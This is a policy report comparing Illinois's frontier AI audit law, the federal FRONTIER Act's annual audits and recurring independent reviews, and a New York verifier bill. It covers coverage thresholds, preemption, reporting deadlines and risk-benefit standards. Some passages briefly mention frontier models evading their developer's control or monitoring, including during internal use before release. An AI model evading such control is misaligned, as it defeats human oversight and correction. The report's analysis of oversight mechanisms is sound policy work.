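# Annual third-party audits and recurring reviews of frontier AI developers compared

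## Why outside checks on frontier AI developers are being written into law

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and legislators fear that the models could help someone build a weapon or cause serious damage without anyone directing them. The first American laws on frontier AI relied on disclosure. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, but do not require them to let outsiders verify what they disclose.

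There was a case for starting with mandatory disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how regulating too early may entrench bad policy and regulating too late may leave the public exposed. SB 53 leaves the design of safety practices to the companies, which hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices so that later laws can draw on it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of state laws, also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

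Details about AI and its risks have come primarily from AI companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). These companies also have the most to lose from that evidence. The article discussed a study of Anthropic's pace of development by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that Anthropic had invited in.

### What an outsider would check

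In the laws and bills, a *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A *frontier AI framework* is a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that the public could not get elsewhere; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer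 or user. The definition excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total.

A developer's safety rules can fail because the developer breaks them (a failure of *compliance*) or because they are too weak even when followed (a failure of *adequacy*). Suppose a developer's framework includes a commitment to test for biological-weapons knowledge before every release. An assessor can check compliance by comparing test records with release dates. To judge adequacy, the assessor must work out whether the test would detect a dangerous model, and whether the safeguards would hold if it did.

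The FRONTIER Act's standard for adequacy is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The test sets no fixed limit on risk, so a model with very large expected benefits could pass with a risk that would make a less beneficial model fail.

### The two designs

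An *annual compliance audit* is an outside check of whether a developer did what its framework and the law require. Illinois made these audits mandatory in 2026, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. The auditor mainly compares the company's conduct with its own framework, which makes the findings specific and fairly easy to defend, but also means a developer with a weak framework can pass. The Act would reduce that problem by having a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks.

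The *recurring review* is an ongoing outside assessment of whether the framework, the governance around it and the safeguards are good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a government-licensed private assessor, would carry out the review. It would report at least every six months, and also when new information overturned an earlier finding. Only the biggest developers would need an IVO, and they would also need the annual audit. The reviewer's question is harder to answer than the auditor's, and the methods for answering it are less settled.

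### From disclosure to verification

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. But on 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026 the administration wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate to oppose a frontier AI bill there. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but later died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

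Outside checks became compulsory that summer. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists independent verification organizations among the draft's provisions, along with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Illinois acted before Congress did, and Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. California followed on 9 September with two laws on standards and registration for AI auditors. Virginia ordered a study of how to license them, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*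 (2026).

The FRONTIER Act reworks part of the June draft. Its sponsors took comments for seven weeks, then narrowed the effect on state law and sharpened the auditing provisions, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases. In the same release, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced in any jurisdiction, but said it still had flaws that needed fixing.

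The FRONTIER Act is not law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day the bill was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing and a combined AI bill that could get a floor vote in December. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described a lack of comprehensive federal legislation. By then Trahan had published an outline of a rewritten bill, but not the full text.

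Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats in that Congress to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. The Senate majority is short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and President Trump can still veto bills that pass.

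### What the federal bill would do to the state laws

Much of the argument over H.R. 9925 concerns *preemption*, the power of federal law to displace state law. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what their own agencies buy. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal Act.

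The text does not define "new", so a state law that predates the Act could be read as imposing nothing new and would survive. The sponsors evidently meant the clause to cover existing laws, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. On the sponsors' reading, the federal audit would displace the Illinois one. California's auditor laws might survive, at least in part, because a duty to register falls on the auditor and Section 9(b) protects only developers.

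Timing is also a problem, because Section 9 would take effect on enactment, while developers would have at least a year after that to publish a framework and commission a first audit. If the clause applies to existing laws, Illinois could lose its power to enforce an audit up to a year before any federal audit was due. The recurring review would come even later, because its one-year period starts only when the Under Secretary licenses an IVO that has room for a client.

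The clause also has no end date, though H.R. 9925 as introduced is narrower than the June draft. That draft would have frozen state laws on the building of AI models for three years, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. Doug Fiefia, the Republican author of the failed Utah bill, was still arguing against a three-year freeze at a panel in December, saying that three years "is a lifetime in AI".

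According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn the clause into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, wants a harmonized national standard and warns that conflicting state rules burden small firms most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises a practical difficulty with a floor: somebody has to decide whether a given state law is "more protective". The answer is not obvious for audits, because Illinois and the federal bill would cover different sets of companies.

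### Who is covered

A developer comes under these duties only if it has trained a frontier model and is also large enough. The size tests differ.

| Law or bill | Size class | Revenue | AI spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Over $500 million a year | No test | Annual compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months | Annual compliance audit |
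| FRONTIER Act | Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months | Annual compliance audit and recurring review |

The federal figures are three-year totals that include affiliated companies, so the lower revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year and the upper one about $1.7 billion. Suppose two companies have each trained a frontier model. A young company with $100 million in yearly sales that had spent $1 billion of investors' money on training would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. A software firm with $600 million in yearly sales that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an Illinois audit but not a federal one. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said in the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on only a "handful of companies".

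### The computing threshold

Both designs depend on a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which has begun to miss models it was meant to catch. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that many took far fewer. Some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier.

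The effect on a legal duty depends on whether the duty applies to the company or to the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer once it "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The phrase has no time limit, so one large training run seems to be enough, and the company stays covered as long as it meets the size tests. Kaplan wrote "most", so some Claude models may be above the line, and Anthropic itself would probably be covered.

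A developer's smaller models might not be covered by these checks. Its framework has to apply only to its *frontier* models. The duty to publish a report before release and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are also limited to frontier models. If a developer trained one model above the threshold in 2025 and five better ones below it in 2026, it would have to undergo an annual audit and, if it were big enough, a recurring review, but its framework would need to cover only the 2025 model. An auditor could then truthfully report full compliance, and an IVO adequate safeguards, even if neither had examined the five models that customers were using.

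In practice the gap may be smaller. A company's governance and monitoring usually serve all its models, so a reviewer who examines them for one model learns something about the rest. A developer can also write a framework that covers everything it builds. Because the auditor checks conduct against the published framework, the audit would then cover the smaller models too. But this lets the developer partly set the scope of its own audit, and it could narrow the framework to make the audit easier. A developer that had never crossed the 10^26 threshold would have no obligations under either design, however capable its models or large its revenue.

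The bill does close one loophole by counting the computing used for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan gave figures that illustrate why this matters when he answered a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss as an industry speed limit. Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text, and lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137, while o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. A limit on pretraining alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

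Even with the later stages counted, a model's total computing can fall below the threshold. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of gains in efficiency, but allows only increases. Greater efficiency calls for lower thresholds, so this is a defect, though one the sponsors could easily fix. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computing needed for a given level of capability fell by a factor of three each year. After two years, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need about 1.1 × 10^25, a ninth of the threshold, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

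Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 had used less pretraining computing than GPT-4.5, so Anthropic was not the only developer getting better models with less computing. But training runs may grow again. The article described the change as a pause caused by a shortage of chips and by cheaper ways to improve a model, and researchers at Epoch AI expected growth to resume with GPT-6. Even then, the largest run would bring only the company and that one model into the law's scope, leaving out smaller, cheaper models with similar abilities.

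Kaplan would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, tracking of how far AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. Anthropic has an interest in how such rules turn out, but the data from OpenAI's models support the same conclusion as its own. The computing count has one advantage over capability tests, which is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. A simpler fix might be to use the spending tests to decide which companies are covered, and then require a framework for each of their models that could pose a catastrophic risk, however much computing it took to train. As introduced, the bill uses spending only as a condition in addition to the 10^26 operations.

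## How an annual compliance audit is carried out

Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires frontier developers to have their safety practices audited, as Dunne (2026) noted two weeks after Governor Pritzker signed the law. Subsection 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) contains the whole requirement. Long passages in section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, match it word for word. The two differ mainly in what the auditor has to test.

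### When the duty begins

The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The size test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor from 1 April 2029.

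The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that day would have almost no conduct to test against it. The Act requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor, but sets no deadline for finishing the audit and no period that the report must cover. A developer could probably hire its first auditor late in 2028, when there would be most of a year's conduct to examine, and publish nothing until 2029.

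Other duties in section 10 have no start date of their own, so they apply from 2027. They include publishing a transparency report with each new model and avoiding misleading statements about risk. It is unclear whether the first audit should reach back to cover them, so an auditor would be wise to specify the audit period in the contract.

The federal schedule has the same weakness, because the FRONTIER Act would make the framework and the first audit due at the same time: one year after enactment or 90 days after a company qualifies, whichever is later. Illinois's schedule is slightly better for companies that qualify after 2028, which need a framework immediately but don't need an auditor until 90 days later.

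### What the auditor tests

The Illinois auditor tests "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which means all of section 10. The developer must publish the framework, follow it, review it every year and post any material change within 30 days with a justification. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company.

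Section 10 also covers transparency reports and redaction, bans materially false or misleading statements, and requires developers to send summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the state, normally every three months. The audit duty is in the same section, so an auditor in the second year could check whether the developer published the first audit report on time.

The audit required by section 10(d), as written, does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, because those are in sections 15 and 20. An auditor would check that the developer has a procedure for responding to safety incidents, because the framework must describe one, but would not have to check whether the developer told the state about an incident within the required 72 hours. The drafters may have intended the audit to cover incident reporting, since section 17 lets the state accept compliance with a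 federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires equivalent audits of risk assessment and "critical safety incident reporting".

The federal clause is even narrower. Its auditor tests compliance with the developer's own published framework, and the federal text refers to that framework where the Illinois text refers to the requirements of the section. If a developer released a model in March and published its transparency report in April, an Illinois auditor would have to describe the delay if it was material, but a federal auditor would have no reason to mention it unless the developer had promised in its framework to publish on time. The Attorney General could still sue.

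The gap is more serious when a framework is incomplete. Both texts require a framework to cover the security of model weights. If a developer's framework left this out, the Illinois auditor would find a breach of section 10(a), but the federal auditor would compare the developer's conduct with that framework and could report full compliance.

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Trahan's rewrite would extend the federal audit to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop further models with little human involvement.

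### The report

Illinois requires seven things in the auditor's report:

1. whether the developer has "substantially complied";
2. any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and recommendations for better compliance;
3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible;
4. the names of the people who worked on the audit;
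5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
6. the method and the nature of the information reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The FRONTIER Act has the same list, with the framework as the standard. Neither text defines "substantially complied" or specifies when a deviation is material, so the auditor has to decide. Suppose a framework requires five safety tests before release, and the developer ran the fifth two days after. One auditor might call the lapse immaterial because the late test found no problems, while another might call it material because the public spent two days using a model that hadn't been fully tested. The second view seems right, since the commitment was to finish testing before release, but neither text rules out the first.

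Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. This deadline doesn't limit how long the auditor can take to deliver the report. The developer can write the summary itself, and many readers will read only the summary. The developer must also keep the full version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

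### New York's proposed version

The first version of New York's RAISE Act required a third party to review a developer's safety plan. Legislators removed the requirement amid concerns about cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. Bill A11636, introduced in the New York State Assembly on 29 July 2026, would bring back an outside check in the form of a yearly report by a "third party verifier".

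The verifier would answer four questions: whether the developer complied with its framework, where the framework needs more clarity and detail for compliance to be assessed, whether the redactions in the developer's published documents were lawful, and whether the developer's statements to the public or to government about catastrophic risk conflict with the verifier's findings. Neither of the other texts has an equivalent of the second question. The fourth is close to the Illinois ban on misleading statements, but the verifier would report on it every year.

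Until the end of 2028, developers could choose any verifier without a financial stake in them. From 1 January 2029, they could use only state-accredited verifiers, under regulations due by July 2028.

| | Illinois Act, section 10(d) | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | New York A11636 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Bill | Bill |
| Tested against | All of section 10 | The developer's framework | The framework, plus its clarity, redactions and public statements |
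| Standard of work | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" | None named; state would regulate access and content |
| Who publishes | Developer, within 30 days of receipt | Developer, within 30 days of receipt | Verifier, within 60 days of completion |
| What the public gets | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary |
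| Retention | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | Same as Illinois | At least 5 years |

A11636 has made little progress. FastDemocracy's *A 11636* (2026) lists no votes and only one action, the bill's referral to the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. The New York State Senate (2026) lists a bill with the same title, which Senator Gounardes introduced on 15 May. Both bills will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends at the end of December unless members pass them first. In November, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* still described the external audit as what set Illinois apart.

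### A lax threshold, faithfully followed

Suppose a developer's framework classifies a model as biologically dangerous, and requires extra safeguards for it, only if it can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen in at least nine trials out of ten. The developer tests a new model before release, and it succeeds in six trials out of ten, so the developer releases it without extra safeguards. A senior officer signs the release decision, the test logs are complete, and the transparency report gives the result accurately.

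An Illinois auditor would find substantial compliance and no material deviations. The Act requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", and this one does. The Act doesn't limit how high a threshold may be. Under the statute, the auditor's recommendations concern the developer's processes "for ensuring compliance", which worked perfectly here, though Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as recommendations for improvement "where appropriate". The seven items are a minimum, so a conscientious auditor could add a paragraph on the threshold, but nothing requires the auditor to write it or the developer to act on it.

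Other Illinois duties might expose the problem indirectly. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, and one of those evaluators might object to the threshold. Outside scientists could read the six-in-ten result in the transparency report and object too. If the developer had told the public that its model could not help a novice make a weapon, the auditor could report a breach of the ban on misleading statements. But if the developer had said only that the model fell below its threshold, the statement would be true.

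The New York verifier would do no better with this framework. "Nine out of ten" is a clear rule, so asking the question about clarity would reveal no problem. That question is useful for vague commitments, such as a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act already requires frameworks to describe these matters "in detail", whereas Illinois requires only a description.

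Someone has to be responsible for judging a developer's threshold if a lax one is to be caught. Under the FRONTIER Act, the recurring review would do this, but only for very large frontier developers. For smaller developers, the only remaining protection would be the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks. These must address each topic the Act lists, but they could require a threshold without limiting where the developer sets it. Even if they did set a limit, the annual auditor would still be testing compliance with the framework, so the government would have to notice for itself that the threshold exceeded the limit.

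A separate New York State Senate bill, S10456, contains a similar proposal. It would have the state's AI office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". A nine-in-ten threshold would be an obvious candidate for such a rule. In the meantime, a new state-backed research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review the frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers. Its staff could at least point out a lax threshold.

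### The case for auditing compliance anyway

A compliance audit covers questions that auditors can already answer. Two competent auditors with the same records should agree on whether a developer ran a test before release, though they may well disagree on whether the threshold should have been nine in ten or three in ten, because no accepted figure exists. The result is also definite enough to act on, since a developer that breaks its own framework breaks Illinois law.

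A compliance audit should cost less than judging adequacy. A compliance auditor can work mostly from records and interviews, while someone judging whether a test would detect a dangerous model may have to build and run a better one. But the audit won't be cheap, because the auditor still needs people who can read an evaluation log and tell whether the developer ran the test it promised.

Some of the benefit comes before the auditor arrives. Developers know an outsider will ask who approved a release, when, and what results they had, so they have to record this at the time. Those records would also help anyone who later investigated an accident. The third item in the report adds pressure to put a named senior person in charge and give that person real authority.

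Developers seem willing to accept this kind of audit. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and, on the day the Illinois House passed it unanimously, released a governance framework designed to fit the California, New York and Illinois laws. That could mean the law is already improving how companies write their commitments. It could also mean that companies are happy to support an audit against commitments they write themselves.

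The design's main drawback is that it gives developers an incentive to set easy commitments, because an audit increases the consequences of breaking one. The duty to publish and justify material changes only weakly counteracts this incentive. If the developer in the example had raised its threshold from five in ten to nine in ten, it would have had to explain the change publicly within 30 days. The Illinois auditor would have checked that it had published a justification, but not whether the justification was sound.

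### The missing standard

American auditors of financial statements follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover planning, evidence and documentation, and they compare the accounts with detailed accounting principles. Frontier AI frameworks have no accepted equivalent. An auditor who follows the financial rules will know to gather sufficient evidence, but not what evidence is sufficient to show that a company tested its models properly for bioweapons knowledge.

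The Illinois Act does not assign anyone to fill this gap. The FRONTIER Act replaces the word "standards" with "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", which describes what exists more accurately but gives the auditor no more guidance. It directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for the recurring assessments but not for the annual audit, for which the Under Secretary may regulate the format and procedure of reports. A11636 would go furthest, with state rules on the verifier's access and the minimum information in each report.

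Until a dedicated standard exists, auditors can draw on existing ones. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, requires an auditor to check first that the criteria are suitable, which includes being reliable enough for different auditors to reach similar conclusions. An auditor applying this to a developer's framework would go through the commitments one by one and list those too vague to test, instead of counting them as met. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI, could help auditors assess internal controls, but neither standard provides a way to judge whether a capability test was sound.

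*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support given the auditor's access, the time spent and the scope. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also recommends that audits cover the whole organization, including internal deployment, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. An Illinois auditor could state the level reached under the sixth item of the report, so that readers would not mistake a limited audit for a thorough one.

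A detailed standard would also have drawbacks. According to Gao and Zhang's (2017) economic analysis, *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgement, and Audit Quality*, tighter standards restrain auditors who would otherwise cut corners, but they also leave less room for judgement, encourage a compliance mentality and weaken the incentive to acquire expertise. The last effect would be especially harmful in frontier AI, where expertise matters so much and methods change quickly. It would be sensible to standardize what auditors disclose about their work before standardizing how they do it.

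### How a box-ticking audit would look

A careless audit and a careful one can both conclude that a developer "substantially complied", so the method section should disclose enough to show the difference. A weak report might mention only a review of policies and interviews with management. A better one would state how many releases the auditor examined, how the auditor chose them, and whether the auditor read the original test logs or a summary prepared by the developer.

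The number of decisions an auditor checks affects the chance of finding a violation. Suppose a developer made 30 release decisions in a year and skipped a required test before three of them. If the auditor checked five decisions at random, the probability that all three violations were among the 25 left unchecked would be (25 × 24 × 23) / (30 × 29 × 28), or about 57%. Checking 15 decisions would reduce the probability of missing all three to about 11%. With so few decisions in a year, the auditor could reasonably check them all.

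Readers can also judge an audit's thoroughness by its assessment of internal controls. An auditor can confirm "designation" from an organization chart, but "empowerment" takes evidence, such as a launch that the responsible officer delayed, or a request for more testing time and its outcome. If the report lists only job titles, the auditor probably didn't check for empowerment. A report with no deviations also deserves a second reading, particularly if the framework is long and none of the listed personnel has ever tested a model.

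## How a recurring review is carried out

An annual auditor could give a clean report to a developer whose framework called a model biologically dangerous only if it succeeded in at least nine of ten trials. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have an independent verification organization (IVO) decide whether such a rule is good enough. Only very large frontier developers would have to retain an IVO. There are roughly five of them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a Canary Institute blog post.

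Some companies that arguably belong in this group would not be reviewed, because the size test requires both high revenue and high spending. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion on AI before it earned anything. King would require only one of the two.

The reviews would also start late, because the one-year period for retaining an IVO begins only when the first IVO with room for a client is licensed. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary's licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first such IVO were then licensed in March 2028, developers would have until March 2029 to retain one, and the first reports might not arrive until September 2029.

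### What the IVO assesses

The IVO would carry out an "ongoing assessment" of the developer's framework, its governance, and how it monitors risks and mitigates those it detects. For the developer with the nine-in-ten threshold, the IVO would ask whether the threshold is too high, whether anyone in the company has the power to stop a release, whether the company would notice a customer trying to make a pathogen, and whether its filters would block that customer.

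The assessment covers the developer's internal use of frontier models as well as the models it releases. A company may use a new model to write code on its own systems for months before releasing it to customers. If the model can evade its developer's control, it could do so during those months, before a review of only released products would begin.

Each report must describe the assessment's scope, the period it covers, the materials and methods, and anything that limited the IVO's ability to assess the framework properly. It must also assess adequacy in detail, identify any failure or material weakness, and recommend corrective actions needed to reach the legal standard. Those actions can include changes to the framework itself, whereas the annual auditor's recommendations concern only how to comply with it. The IVO's lead partner must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing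 material. An IVO can hire specialists for part of the work, such as a laboratory to design biological tests, but it remains responsible for the result.

### The reporting calendar

The IVO decides how often to report, based on its professional judgement of how severe the risks are and how quickly they are changing. It must report at least once every six months, and the Under Secretary's regulations could limit its discretion further. The bill gives the developer no say in the interval. Whether six months is a short enough maximum depends on how fast the models and their uses change.

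Each regular report starts a sequence of deadlines:

| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | IVO | Send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| Day 14 | Developer | Tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrective actions |
| Day 21 at the latest | IVO | Within 7 days of getting that answer, send the developer a signed opinion on whether the actions are adequate |
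| Day 30 | Developer | Send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the IVO's opinion; publish a summary and redacted copy of the IVO's original report |

In a hypothetical case, an IVO delivers its report on 3 September 2029. It recommends lowering the biological threshold from nine in ten to three in ten and adding a filter to the model the developer has already released. By 17 September, the developer replies that it will add the filter but keep the threshold. By 24 September, the IVO gives its opinion that this is inadequate because the developer could release its next model with no filter. The Under Secretary receives that opinion by 3 October, and the next regular report is due by 3 March 2030.

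Sending the report to both recipients at once prevents the developer from negotiating over the final version before the government sees it. But the bill does not mention drafts, so an IVO could presumably still show one to the developer and soften it before sending the final report.

The developer, not the IVO, passes the opinion on to the Under Secretary. The developer has at least nine days between the opinion and the day-30 deadline, which it could use to improve its plans. The IVO would have no duty to issue another opinion on the revised plans, so the Under Secretary might receive them alongside criticism of the old ones.

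The public would learn less than the Under Secretary. The developer must publish the original report, with redactions, but not its response or the IVO's opinion of that response. In the example, readers would learn in October that the IVO considered the threshold too high, but not that the developer had refused to lower it. They could infer the refusal only by checking whether the published framework had changed. They could not get the response or the opinion through a freedom-of-information request, because the bill exempts what the Under Secretary receives. Withholding these documents seems a poor choice, since the developer's answer is often the most informative part of such an exchange.

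### Reports outside the schedule

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, to check whether the developer had carried out corrective actions, or to monitor a significant change in risk, such as an incident or a substantial modification to a model. The order could go to the developer or to "a licensed IVO", which appears to let the Under Secretary choose a different IVO from the one the developer retained. This matters for validating findings, because an IVO that repeated its own work would probably repeat its mistakes.

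The bill is unclear about whether the 14-day and 30-day deadlines and the duty to publish apply to a report from an ordered assessment. They apply to reports "under subsection (f)", which is the part on regular reports. The Under Secretary could probably settle this through regulations on reporting procedures.

The IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. It could determine that safeguards it had found acceptable are not, that corrective actions it had judged sufficient are not, or that a statement in the developer's post-assessment report is wrong or misleading. The determination must be based on new information, a newly emerged capability or a material change to the model. The supplemental report must explain the new conclusion, recommend any further corrective actions and assess whether a catastrophe is imminent. If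 one is, the IVO must also refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has seven more to give its opinion of the response. The developer must send both to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report. If researchers published a way around the new filter and the IVO concluded on 7 January 2030 that the filter was no longer enough, its report would be due by 14 January and the developer's submission to the Under Secretary by 4 February. Without this procedure, the problem might have gone unreported until the regular report in March.

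The seven days run from the IVO's determination, not from the event that prompted it, so an IVO that took two months to decide would not be late. The IVO might also learn of an event late, because Section 5 requires the developer to provide information "upon request" but not to volunteer it, and the developer's incident reports go to the Under Secretary. An IVO would need to ask regularly for new test results and incident records, or include in its contract a duty for the developer to share them.

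The bill also does not require supplemental reports to be published. In the example, the public could still read October's report recommending the filter, while only the government and the developer had the January report finding that the filter was no longer enough. Publishing a report on a broken filter could help someone exploit it. But the bill already allows redactions for cybersecurity and public safety, and the developer could at least say that the IVO no longer stands by its earlier recommendation.

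### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Rep. Trahan's office describes "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as the benchmark for the IVO's assessment. The mitigation must be "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The most natural way to apply this is to compare expected values. The IVO would multiply the size of each possible benefit by its probability and add the results to get *B*. It would do the same for catastrophes, allowing for the effect of the safeguards, to get *R*. The model would pass if *B* is greater than *R*.

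The model in the biological example succeeded in six trials out of ten. To apply the standard, the IVO has to turn that score into a yearly probability of mass death. It needs to estimate how many people will seriously try to use the model for an attack, how many of them will get the help they want, and how many of those will succeed because of it. It also has to estimate the number of deaths and express deaths and economic benefits in the same unit.

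The table below illustrates these estimates for two IVOs, using invented figures. Both IVOs assume that a successful attack would kill a million people, value each life at $10 million, and expect the model to bring benefits worth $20 billion a year.

| | IVO A | IVO B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 5 | 10 |
| Share that get the help they want from the model | 10% | 25% |
| Chance that each of those succeeds | 0.1% | 0.2% |
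| Yearly probability of an attack | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss a year | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected benefit a year | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Finding | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

No single estimate differs by more than a factor of two and a half, and competent specialists could easily disagree by that much. Multiplied together, these differences produce a tenfold difference in risk and opposite findings.

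The IVOs could narrow one of the gaps if each hired people to try to get dangerous help from the model and counted how often they succeeded. It is much harder to estimate the number of future attackers, or how often a novice with good advice would succeed with a real pathogen. Ten years without an attack would be almost no evidence for IVO A's estimate over IVO B's, because the chance of that is about 99.5% if IVO A is right and about 95% if IVO B is right.

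The benefits are uncertain too, because the bill does not specify what to compare the model with. Customers might gain $20 billion a year compared with having no such model, but only $2 billion compared with using a competitor's. At the lower figure, even IVO A would find the risk unacceptable. If the developer uses the model only internally, the IVO would have to estimate the value of faster research inside one company, mostly from that company's own evidence. Safety specialists have no particular expertise in estimating such benefits.

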